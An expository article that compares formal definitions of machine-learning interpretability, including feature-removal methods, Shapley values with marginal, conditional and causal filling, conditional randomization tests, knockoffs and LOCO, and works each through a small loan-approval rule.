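# Defining interpretability: importance tests, minimal sufficient features and causal explanations

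## What would a formal definition of interpretability have to settle?

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model works, or why it produced a particular output. A model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to data. It takes the values of input variables and returns a prediction, such as a price, a diagnosis or the next word of a text. Each input variable, such as an income field, a word or a pixel, is called a feature. Some models are short enough to write on an index card, but others contain billions of fitted numbers, and nobody can tell from reading those numbers why an input led to an output. Lenders, doctors and courts still act on such predictions, and the people affected want to know the reasons for them.

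A loan decision small enough to work through by hand makes the problem concrete. A lender approves an application if the income is adequate ($x_1$) and, in addition, either the credit history is clean ($x_2$) or there is a guarantor ($x_3$), someone who promises to repay if the borrower does not. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the rule is

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_1 \wedge (x_2 \vee x_3),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or", and $f = 1$ means approval. Of the eight possible applications the rule approves three: (1,1,1), (1,1,0) and (1,0,1). Our applicant has an adequate income, a clean history and a guarantor, so the input is (1,1,1) and the lender approves the loan.

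A question about a model can be local, about one prediction ("Why did this applicant get the loan?"), or global, about the model as a whole ("What does the lender's rule rely on across all applicants?"). The answers can differ. For example, the size of a payment may strongly affect a fraud detector's decisions in general but have no effect when the card has been reported stolen, because the detector blocks that card at any amount.

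The lender's rule is interpretable in itself, since anyone can read it. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reserve the word "interpretable" for models of this kind, whose designers spell out the decision logic and keep it small enough for a person to follow. Large language models have no known form like that, so researchers usually have to rely on post-hoc explanations, which come from a second procedure that examines the finished model. A saliency map, for example, marks the pixels to which an image classifier's output is most sensitive. However, as Zhong (2026) notes in *GFGE*, some authors distinguish "interpretability" from "explainability" and others use the two words interchangeably.

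A person can know the lender's rule perfectly and still be unsure which of the applicant's three advantages explain the approval. The formal definitions differ on such questions, which arise for a three-input rule as much as for a neural network.

### A word without an agreed meaning

For years, authors called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) considered whether they shared a definition that nobody had written down or the term was ill-defined. The literature suggested it was ill-defined. Some authors wanted interpretability to create trust, others to reveal causes in the data, and others to expose unfair decisions, and a model that serves one of these aims may not serve the others.

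Lipton also split transparency into three properties. A person might be able to step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, each input and fitted number might have an intuitive meaning, or the training procedure might be well understood, for example because mathematicians can prove that it always arrives at the same solution. A model can have one of these properties without the others. Linear models, which add up weighted features, are often said to be more interpretable than neural networks, and this is reasonable when it refers to the training procedure. But nobody can step through a sum with thousands of terms, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow. Individual weights can also be misleading. The weight that links vaccination to flu risk, for example, may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Lipton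 advised anyone making a claim about interpretability to fix a definition first.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, took up the question of evidence. They defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and they conceded that a formal definition of explanation remained elusive. Their complaint was that researchers mostly relied on knowing interpretability when they saw it. In its place they proposed three levels of evaluation:

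- Application-grounded evaluation puts explanations in front of real users doing real work, such as doctors making diagnoses, and measures whether the work improves.
- Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks and often lay people. A participant might see an explanation and an input, and then try to predict the model's output.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a formal property, such as how few features an explanation mentions, and scores methods on it as a stand-in for quality.

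Doshi-Velez and Kim thought the last level was most appropriate once human experiments had validated the stand-in. A formal definition of interpretability is such a stand-in, so this condition applies to it.

Researchers largely went on building methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model read 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classed 77% as proposing new methods, 11% as formally defining what an explanation should achieve, and 11% as including a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the percentages are approximate. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched the wider literature by keyword and found 18,254 papers, of which 128 (0.7%) reported a human study. Both surveys found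 a smaller share of papers with human studies than Doshi-Velez and Kim had hoped for. The surveys drew on different pools of papers, which may account for much of the gap between their results.

Ten years after Lipton's paper, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) still cite it in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* for the statement that interpretability is subjective and has no formal definition, then adopt a precise definition for their own purposes. Papers now usually do this. Researchers still disagree about whether a universal definition is possible, and *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) addresses that dispute.

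### Choices behind any definition

A formal definition of interpretability has to settle whether an explanation should be accurate about the model or about the world. Lipton retells a case in which a model learned to predict deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and more of them survived. It is therefore true that the model lowers its risk estimate when a patient has asthma, but false that asthma protects people with pneumonia. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care first could do serious harm.

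An auditor who wants to know what the model has learned needs statements about the model, while a doctor who wants to know what keeps patients alive needs true statements about the world. If they compare explanations without noticing this difference, each will think the other's method is wrong. Much of the argument over which explanation method is correct is a disagreement of this kind, and mathematics can't resolve it because the answer depends on what the person asking wants to know. Below, an explanation is "faithful" if it accurately describes what the model computes, whether or not it is true of the world.

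Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, make the split exact by defining when a feature is irrelevant. For the model, feature $j$ is irrelevant if some function $g$ of the other features gives the same output everywhere, $f(x) = g(x_{-j})$, where $x_{-j}$ is all the features except the $j$th. This definition does not depend on data. For the world, one definition is that the feature $X_j$ and the outcome $Y$ are statistically independent, which is a claim about a population and does not involve the model. The lender's rule does not use postcode, so postcode is irrelevant to the model, but it may still predict who repays.

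A formal definition also has to settle the unit of explanation. Single features work well for a loan form but badly for a photograph, where one pixel means almost nothing. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the basic pieces of an explanation "cognitive chunks". These might be raw features, derived ones such as "neurological disorder" for a collection of diseases, or typical examples. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2019) lets the user test groups of features together, so that a whole animal in a picture can count as one item. Grouping can change which features count as important, as well as how the explanation is presented. When two features carry the same information, removing either one may leave the model's output unchanged, even though removing both changes it.

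The choice is harder still inside a neural network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that, in one sense, we already know every low-level causal fact about a network, because we have all its parameters and can compute anything from them. This complete account is perfectly faithful but gives almost no understanding. So besides requiring faithfulness, a definition needs some restriction on the pieces from which an explanation may be built.

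Last, a formal definition has to settle what would make an explanation wrong. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found that a standard analysis picked out brain regions that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an equivalent for neural networks. The experimenters replaced the trained parameters of BERT, a language model, with random numbers and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Although the randomized network had learned nothing, some of its internal activity still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a small classifier could partly recover the answer from that activity.

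A standard statistical correction removes the correlations in this example, but the same paper surveys harder cases, including saliency maps that look just as plausible after someone has scrambled the model. Plausibility is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is correct. A usable definition has to state what observation would refute an explanation, and the paper recommends comparing results against a randomised network. It also notes that several incompatible explanations may fit the same model equally well. Unless a definition accepts them all as correct or gives a reason to prefer one, two analysts can follow it faithfully and contradict each other.

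### Terms from statistics and causal inference

The formal definitions borrow several terms, including "null hypothesis", which is the statement that nothing of interest is going on and which a test is designed to reject. For a coin, the null hypothesis might be that the coin is fair. For a feature, it is that the feature does not matter, in some specified sense.

A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of evidence at least as extreme as what was observed. A fair coin gives nine or more heads in ten tosses with probability 11/1024, so nine heads yield a p-value of about 0.011. This is not the probability that the coin is fair. When an analyst runs many tests, some p-values can be small by chance. Someone who tests 1,000 irrelevant features and accepts every p-value below 0.05 should expect about 50 false findings. The same mistake made the dead salmon appear to have emotions.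 Analysts therefore often control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among the features they declare important.

Conditional independence means a feature gives no further information about the outcome once we know the other features, in symbols $Y \perp X_j \mid X_{-j}$. For example, children with bigger feet read better, but once we know a child's age, foot size doesn't help predict how well they read.

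An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, which differs from observing it at that value. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, use causal models in which each variable has an equation that determines its value from the others. To intervene on $X$, they replace its equation with $X = x$ and leave every other equation unchanged.

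### Three families of definition

One family of approaches tests a feature's importance by starting from the null hypothesis that the feature is irrelevant and looking for evidence against it. Raskutti and colleagues stress that this covers several distinct questions, since a feature may be associated with an outcome, add information beyond the other features, improve predictions, alter the model's output or have a causal effect. Burns and colleagues apply the idea to single predictions by replacing a feature with random but plausible values and checking whether the model's actual output is surprisingly extreme compared with the resulting outputs. For the loan, an analyst would check how unusual the approval is compared with the model's decisions using random but plausible credit histories.

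Minimal sufficient sets come from logic and can be defined without data or probabilities. A set of features is sufficient if every input that shares the applicant's values on those features receives the same prediction, so a single counterexample refutes a claim of sufficiency. The set is minimal if dropping any feature would make it insufficient. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore treat interpretability as how succinctly one can justify a prediction. In the applicant's case, we would look for which of the three advantages would guarantee approval even if we knew nothing about the rest.

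Causal definitions are based on interventions. Chockler and Halpern start from the everyday test of whether the outcome would have been different but for some fact, and refine it for cases where several facts were involved. In the loan example, the everyday test is whether the lender would have refused this applicant without a guarantor. Geiger and colleagues judge whether a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of a complicated network by checking whether interventions on the algorithm match interventions on the network's internal parts.

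Some of these calculations need values for the features that an explanation leaves out. Unless stated otherwise, each absent feature in the loan example is 1 with probability one half, independently of the other features. This assumption keeps the arithmetic short and rules out correlations between features as the reason two definitions disagree about this applicant. Among real applicants, though, people with adequate incomes probably have clean credit histories more often than people without.

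## What does it mean to remove a feature from a prediction?

To measure how much the guarantor helped our applicant, we could compare the approval with the decision the lender would have made without any information about guarantors. But the lender's rule can't produce a decision without all three inputs. Most trained models also need all their inputs, and *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 explanation methods that deal with this limitation by simulating the removal of features.

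Most of these methods keep the model as it is and put other values in the gaps. Let $S$ be the set of features we keep, $x_S$ their values for this applicant, and $\bar S$ the remaining features, which we treat as absent. The restricted prediction is the model's average output when we draw the absent values from some reference distribution $q$:

$$f_S(x) = \mathbb{E}_{X_{\bar S} \sim q}\,[\,f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\,].$$

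If $S$ contains every feature, this is the ordinary prediction. If $S$ is empty, it is the model's average output before we know anything about the applicant. Covert and colleagues add the condition that two inputs with the same values on $S$ must have the same restricted prediction, since otherwise the prediction still depends on the absent features. Some image methods fail this condition because they only blur the pixels they are supposed to remove, which leaves a mountain, for example, still recognizable.

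### Four ways to fill the gaps

The simplest option is a fixed baseline, in which every absent feature takes a default value, such as zero, the population average or a grey pixel. This needs only one run of the model for each set $S$. However, the model processes the default as if it were the feature's real value. If 0 means "no guarantor" and we also use it for "unknown", removing the guarantor feature makes an applicant who has a guarantor look the same as one who never had one.

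Marginal filling draws the absent values from the whole population, whatever the values of the retained features. To remove credit history and guarantor, we pick a random past applicant, copy both fields from that person's file, attach them to our applicant's income, and run the model. We repeat this many times and average the results. Copying the two fields together preserves any relationship between them but breaks their relationship with income.

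Conditional filling draws the absent values only from people who share the retained ones, so that $f_S(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. If we know that the applicant has an adequate income, we copy the other fields from applicants with adequate incomes. This is easy with a few yes-or-no features, but with dozens of continuous ones there may be nobody in the data who matches. The analyst then has to estimate the conditional distribution. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) note this difficulty in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*.

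The last option is to try every possible value of the absent features and look at the range of outputs instead of an average. If we keep only the applicant's income, the output can be 0 or 1. If we keep income and clean history, the output is always 1, so those two features are a sufficient set.

Some researchers instead train a new model without the feature. This avoids having to fill in a value for the feature, but the result describes the new model, not the one that made the decision.

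In the loan example each absent feature is 1 with probability one half, independently of the others, so marginal and conditional filling give the same restricted predictions:

| Features kept | $f_S$ | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3/8 | The rule approves three of the eight possible applications |
| Income | 3/4 | The rule refuses only if history and guarantor are both missing |
| History, guarantor, or both | 1/2 | Approval now depends on income alone |
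| Income and at least one other | 1 | Approval is certain |

### Dividing the credit

The applicant's full prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 3/8, which leaves a difference of 5/8 to explain. How much of it is due to income depends on what we already know. If we learn the income first, the restricted prediction rises from 3/8 to 3/4, a gain of 3/8. If we learn it after the credit history, the restricted prediction rises from 1/2 to 1, a gain of 1/2.

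Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of handling this in 1953, for the problem of sharing a team's earnings among its members. We consider every order in which the features could arrive, record how much each feature adds when it arrives, and take the average. For $n$ features, the Shapley value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(f_{S \cup \{j\}}(x) - f_S(x)\big),$$

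where $N$ is the set of all features and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ arrive before $j$. The loan example has six orders:

| Order of arrival | Income adds | History adds | Guarantor adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, history, guarantor | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Income, guarantor, history | 3/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| History, income, guarantor | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| History, guarantor, income | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
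| Guarantor, income, history | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Guarantor, history, income | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Average | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

The three averages add up to 5/8 because the gains in each row add up to 5/8. Income gets most of the credit because approval requires it, while history and guarantor can substitute for each other.

Shapley values are popular partly because they are the only scores with four properties, which Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) list in *Causal Shapley Values*:

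- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set of other features get the same score.
- Null player: a feature that never adds anything gets zero.
- Linearity: if we combine several models in a weighted sum, the scores combine in the same way.

These properties concern the restricted predictions, so they don't determine what values should replace the removed features. With a fixed baseline of (0,0,0), an applicant with no advantages, the same formula gives 2/3 to income and 1/6 each to history and guarantor. With a baseline of (1,0,0), an applicant who has only an adequate income, income gets 0 and the other two get 1/2 each. All of these are correct Shapley values for the same decision, and they differ because they compare our applicant with different people.

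### A feature the model does not use

Marginal and conditional filling can give different results when features are correlated. Suppose the lender also records whether each applicant has a permanent job ($x_4$). In the lender's data, everyone with a permanent job has an adequate income and nobody else does, so $x_4$ always equals $x_1$. The approval rule is unchanged and does not use $x_4$. Our applicant has a permanent job.

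With marginal filling, $x_4$ never changes the restricted prediction. Its Shapley value is zero and the other three values stay the same.

With conditional filling, we can infer from a permanent job ($x_4$) that the applicant's income ($x_1$) is adequate. Learning either one therefore raises the restricted prediction from 3/8 to 3/4, and whichever of the two comes second adds nothing. In a quarter of all orders, $x_1$ comes first and adds 3/8. In another quarter, it comes before $x_4$ but after at least one of the other two features, and adds 1/2. Its Shapley value is therefore 3/32 + 1/8 = 7/32, and $x_4$ has the same value. History and guarantor rise slightly, from 1/12 to 3/32 each. Income therefore loses more than half its credit, most of it to the job feature, which the lender's rule doesn't use.

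Marginal filling avoids this result, but it can create combinations of features that never occur in the data. When we keep the applicant's income and draw $x_4$ from the population, half the draws describe somebody with an adequate income and no permanent job. This is harmless here because the rule does not use $x_4$, but a model that uses both features might make arbitrary predictions for these applicants.

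A feature's score also depends on how we summarise the restricted predictions. Suppose we remove one feature at a time, keep all the others, and fill conditionally. Removing $x_4$ doesn't change the prediction, and neither does removing $x_1$, because we can recover $x_1$ from $x_4$. Both features score zero, even though the lender refuses everyone without an adequate income. Tests built on conditional filling behave the same way, which suits someone who wants to know whether a feature adds information beyond the others.

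### True to the model or true to the data?

The dispute over which filling is right grew out of SHAP, a widely used software package for computing Shapley values. Its designers defined the restricted prediction with conditional filling, but used marginal filling as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that these attempts were a mistake and that marginal filling was the right definition.

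Their argument is causal. They distinguish an applicant's real attributes from the numbers that someone enters into the model. The real attributes may influence each other in complicated ways, but only the entered numbers cause the model's output. We can change one of those numbers and leave the rest alone, whatever would happen in the world. If we set the inputs in $S$ to $x_S$ by intervention, the other inputs keep their usual distribution, so

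$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})],$$

where $do$ marks a value set from outside instead of observed, and the right-hand side is marginal filling. Nobody needs to know how jobs, incomes and credit histories affect one another to compute it.

Janzing and colleagues also explain why an unused feature can get credit even though Shapley values have the null-player property. The property applies to the function that takes a set of features and returns a restricted prediction. Under conditional filling, that function depends on whether $x_4$ is in the set, even though the model does not use $x_4$.

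Their experiments add little to this argument. They tested both fillings on linear models and counted $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$ as the correct score for feature $j$, where $\alpha_j$ is its weight. For a linear model, this score is the marginal Shapley value, so their finding that marginal filling came closer follows from their choice of correct score.

The main objection to marginal filling is that models behave erratically on inputs unlike any they were trained on. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a medical model that uses both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status among patients creates pregnant men as often as pregnant women. In a simulation, they made two of ten features strongly correlated and trained two flexible kinds of model, random forests and neural networks. Shuffling made the correlated pair look more important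 than three other features with the same true effect. With linear models, shuffling ranked the features correctly. The flexible models had no training data for the combinations that shuffling created, and a random forest makes predictions in such regions by averaging the nearest training examples.

The errors can be very large. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted several models to Boston house prices, which average about 22.5 in the data. For one house, a regression model with interaction terms predicted 6.0, and SHAP attributed 448 to the local tax rate. The model predicted –1000 for one of the artificial houses used to compute that figure. It had predicted the prices of real houses well, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the problem. A random forest trained on the same data was much less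 affected, which suggests that the size of the errors depends heavily on the model.

Conditional filling also has an argument in its favor. Suppose a model correctly outputs the probability that an applicant will repay, given all the features. With conditional filling, the restricted prediction is the probability of repayment given only the retained features. Covert and colleagues argue that no other way of removing features is consistent with the rules of probability. This is a good reason to use conditional filling to measure information about repayment, but Janzing and colleagues asked a different question, about the model's inputs.

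The two positions differ most clearly on a second hypothetical lender, whose rule is $x_4 \wedge (x_2 \vee x_3)$. It checks for a permanent job where the first lender checks income. Since the two features always match, both lenders make the same decision about every real applicant. Conditional filling gives both rules identical Shapley values, because it uses only their outputs on applicants who could occur. Marginal filling gives 11/24 to income at the first lender and 11/24 to the job at the second. An auditor checking whether a lender uses a forbidden field needs to tell these rules apart, and can do so only by testing them on applicants who do not exist.

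In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) concluded that the right choice depends on the application. They trained a model on LendingClub loans to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and reset the top-ranked features to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This is almost guaranteed for a linear model like theirs, because the marginal value measures what happens when we reset a feature to its average. Still, the marginal value is the relevant measure for an applicant who wants to know which entries on the form led to a refusal.

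For the opposite case, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional filling recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal filling did, because it gave credit to relevant genes that the lasso had dropped. The researchers then tried a linear model that spreads its weights across correlated features. With marginal filling, this model worked about as well and took seconds to fit, while the calculations for conditional filling had taken six hours. A scientist who wants explanations that are true to the data may therefore do better to change the model than the filling method.

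Chen and colleagues also found a counterpart of $x_4$ in real data. They predicted deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, and left out body mass index. Conditional filling still assigned it some of the credit. They think this could help detect bias, since a model may rely on stand-ins for a sensitive feature that its designers deliberately excluded. However, an auditor cannot tell from the score alone whether the model uses the sensitive feature or only something correlated with it.

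The disagreement continues. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, calls the choice of filling "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based explanation. It recommends marginal filling for debugging and conditional filling for measuring predictive importance. In *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data*, Blesch, Watson and Wright (2022) similarly treat the two as answers to different questions and warn against interpreting one as the other.

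### Using a known causal order

Neither way of filling in the removed features uses knowledge of which features cause which. Heskes and colleagues proposed causal Shapley values to include this knowledge. They also define the restricted prediction by intervention, as $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$, but they intervene on the real attributes instead of the numbers entered into the model. For example, giving someone a permanent job also changes that person's income.

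Heskes and colleagues' main example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. from the date and the weather. The season affects the temperature, which affects rentals. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13°C and the model predicted similar numbers of rentals, 6,117 and 6,241. Marginal Shapley values explain both predictions in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature. But 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. Causal Shapley values credit the season for its effect through temperature, so they explain the two days differently. Heskes and colleagues draw on psychology to argue that people find such explanations more natural, but they leave confirming this to future user studies.

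Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye and colleagues introduced in *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), use causal knowledge differently. They keep conditional filling but average only over feature orders in which causes come before their effects. This gives up the symmetry property but lets the method work with partial causal knowledge. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains that an analyst who knows only that one feature comes first can fix that feature's place and leave the order of the others unrestricted.

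In the loan example, a permanent job presumably causes an adequate income. We could also imagine that $x_4$ is a "premium customer" label that the lender assigns to anyone with an adequate income. The data and the model would be exactly the same, but the causal order would be reversed:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Conditional | 7/32 | 3/32 | 3/32 | 7/32 |
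| Causal, $x_4$ is a job | 7/32 | 3/32 | 3/32 | 7/32 |
| Causal, $x_4$ is a label | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Asymmetric, $x_4$ is a job | 0 | 3/32 | 3/32 | 7/16 |
| Asymmetric, $x_4$ is a label | 7/16 | 3/32 | 3/32 | 0 |

The job gets causal credit and the label gets none, because giving someone a job raises their income and changing a label does not. The asymmetric values also give the job all the credit that it would otherwise share with income, because income is always added after the job and contributes nothing new.

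This makes asymmetric values sensitive to the assumed order of the features, even when that order should not matter. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. Each feature gets 1/4 when the output is 1. If we assume that the first feature precedes the second, even though neither influences the other, the first feature's asymmetric value is 0 and the second's is 1/2.

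A recent medical application shows how much the order can matter. Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, studied 845 patients with colorectal cancer and a model that predicted how long they would survive without a relapse. They measured its accuracy with the C-index, roughly the share of pairs of patients that the model ranks in the right order, where guessing scores 0.5. The full model scored 0.754. When they removed all the genetic data and retrained the model, the score fell only to 0.731. This small drop can understate the importance of the genes, because the stage of the tumour carries much of the same information and can make up for their absence.

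They therefore used Shapley values to divide the model's accuracy, instead of a single prediction, among the features. Ordinary Shapley values with conditional filling assigned 0.130 to the genes and 0.091 to tumour stage. The researchers then required the genes to be added before tumour stage, reasoning that genetic changes drive the disease. This raised the genes' share to 0.173 and lowered tumour stage's share to 0.062.

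Van de Wiel and colleagues built the assumption that genes drive tumour stage into their calculation, so the increase from 0.130 to 0.173 is not evidence for it. They warn against interpreting the values causally without further assumptions. They chose asymmetric over causal Shapley values because the causal version would also have required them to know why the genes are correlated with features such as age and tumour site, which clinical researchers often don't know.

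## When does a feature matter to an outcome, given all the others?

Shapley values divide credit among features, but they do not show whether a feature matters at all. In a finite sample, almost every feature gets a nonzero score, and some of these scores are only noise. To test whether a feature matters, we need an exact null hypothesis. In *Panning for Gold*, Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) call a feature null if it is independent of the outcome given all the other features, written $Y \perp X_j \mid X_{-j}$, and relevant otherwise.

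This definition involves an outcome and a population, but no model. The lender mainly cares about repayment, but its own decision is also an outcome and is easier to calculate with. If $Y$ is the decision, the guarantor is relevant, because among applicants with an adequate income and no clean history, only those with a guarantor get the loan. The definition is global, meaning it applies to the whole population, so the guarantor is relevant even though our applicant has a clean history and would have got the loan anyway.

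Relevance also differs from correlation. Candès and colleagues give the example of an outcome that is 1 when exactly one of two coin tosses is heads. Each toss by itself is independent of the outcome, but the two together determine it, so both are relevant. Conversely, foot size is correlated with how well children read but is irrelevant once we know their age.

The definition fails when features duplicate each other, like the permanent job and the adequate income. Both are then null, so discarding every null feature would remove both. Adding a little random noise to one copy solves this formally, because the noisy copy is then null and the original is relevant. Researchers usually assume that no feature is an exact function of the others.

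### Redrawing one feature

An obvious test, looking up the p-value for the feature's weight in a fitted regression, can fail badly even when the regression has the right form. Candès and colleagues showed this by simulating logistic regressions, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, with 500 observations and 200 features. A null feature should get a p-value below 0.05 in 5% of data sets, but it got one in 17% to 19%. P-values below 0.001 were 15 to 23 times as common as they should have been. Results were similar with ten times as many observations and features.

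Their alternative is the conditional randomization test. Suppose the lender has records of 1,000 loans from before it adopted its rule, and wants to know whether a guarantor is relevant to repayment, given income and credit history. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a statistic $T$ that measures the feature's apparent importance, and compute it on the real data. Here the lender groups borrowers with the same income and history, compares repayment rates with and without a guarantor in each group, and averages the differences. Suppose the result is 6 percentage points.
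2. Redraw the guarantor column. Each borrower gets a new value from the distribution of guarantors among people with the same income and history, whether or not the borrower repaid. If 30% of people with adequate incomes and clean histories have guarantors, each such borrower gets one with probability 0.3.
3. Compute $T$ again with the new column, leaving everything else unchanged.
4. Repeat the second and third steps $K$ times, and count the redraws for which $T$ is at least as large as it was on the real data.

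The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of redraws with } T \text{ at least as large}}{K + 1}.$$

With $K = 99$, if two redraws reach 6 points, then $p = 3/100 = 0.03$. If none do, $p = 0.01$, the smallest value that 99 redraws can give.

The test works because, if the guarantor is null, the real column has the same distribution as the redrawn ones, even after we take repayment into account. The 100 columns are then interchangeable, so the real one has at most a 3% chance of ranking among the top three. This argument holds however repayment depends on the features, and for any statistic, including a score from a badly fitted neural network. A poor statistic reduces the test's power, its probability of detecting a relevant feature, but does not cause extra false positives.

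However, the analyst must know the distribution of the tested feature given the others. Traditional methods make strong assumptions about how the outcome depends on the features and few about the features themselves, while Candès and colleagues do the reverse. They think this is reasonable when an experimenter controls the features, as in some genetic experiments, or when there are many records without outcomes. A lender, for example, may have far more applications than completed loans. But the tested feature must be related to the others in the same way in both sets of records. The lender's records don't meet this condition, because under its current rule every approved borrower without a clean history has a guarantor, which is not true of applicants in general.

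### Testing many features at once

The conditional randomization test takes a lot of computation when there are many features. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the usual way to control the false discovery rate at a level $q$, accepts $R$ discoveries among $p$ features only if their p-values are all at most $qR/p$. Making 10 discoveries among 1,000 features at a rate of 10% therefore requires p-values of at most 0.001. This takes at least 999 redraws per feature, or nearly a million calculations of $T$, each of which may involve fitting a model.

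Knockoffs avoid this problem by testing all the features together. For each feature $X_j$, the analyst generates a fake copy $\tilde X_j$ without looking at the outcome. Swapping any set of features with their copies must leave the joint distribution of features and copies unchanged. Shuffled columns would not be good enough, because shuffling destroys the correlations between features, and a null feature that is correlated with a relevant one could then look more important than its copy.

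The analyst then fits one model to the originals and copies together and calculates a difference for each pair, such as

$$W_j = |\hat b_j| - |\hat b_{j+p}|,$$

where $\hat b_j$ is the weight of the original and $\hat b_{j+p}$ is the weight of its copy. For a relevant feature, $W_j$ should be large and positive. For a null feature the original and the copy are interchangeable, so $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore indicates how many of the large positive values are false. The procedure selects every feature with $W_j \geq t$, where $t$ is the smallest positive threshold that satisfies

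$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \leq -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \geq t\}} \leq q.$$

If 30 features have $W_j \geq t$ and two have $W_j \leq -t$, the ratio is $(1 + 2)/30 = 0.1$, which just meets the limit for $q = 0.1$. If the copies are exact, this procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below $q$ for any sample size, however the outcome depends on the features.

At $q = 0.1$ the procedure selects either no features or at least ten, because the numerator is at least 1, so it would never select anything from the lender's three-field form. It is better suited to genetics. Candès and colleagues reanalysed a study of Crohn's disease and made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis, using approximate copies that matched only the averages and correlations of the real genetic data. In their simulations the conditional randomization test had more power than knockoffs but required a huge amount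 of computation.

### Measuring lost accuracy

A relevant feature should usually help to predict the outcome, so we can also test relevance by removing the feature and measuring how much accuracy falls. Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), which Lei and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a second model without the feature. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, write its score as

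$$\text{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}[L(Y, \hat f_{-j}(X_{-j}))] - \mathbb{E}[L(Y, \hat f(X))],$$

where $\hat f$ is the full model, $\hat f_{-j}$ is the model trained without feature $j$, and $L$ is a measure of error, such as squared error. Conditional permutation keeps the original model and replaces the feature with a redraw from its distribution given the other features.

We can compute both scores for the lender's decision, using squared error and our usual three independent features. The full rule predicts the decision perfectly, so its error is 0. Without the guarantor field, the decision is uncertain only for applicants with an adequate income and no clean history, who make up a quarter of the population. The best prediction for them is 1/2, which gives a squared error of 1/4, so the LOCO score is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. If we redraw the guarantor field instead, the new value is wrong half the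 time, which reverses the decision for the same quarter of applicants. The other score is therefore 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8.

| Feature | Retrain without it | Redraw it and keep the model |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 3/16 | 3/8 |
| Clean history | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| Guarantor | 1/16 | 1/8 |

The scores in the last column are exactly twice those in the middle one. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) prove in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* that this always holds for squared error and the best possible predictors. They object to classifications that treat retraining and redrawing as measuring different things, because both estimate the same property of the population.

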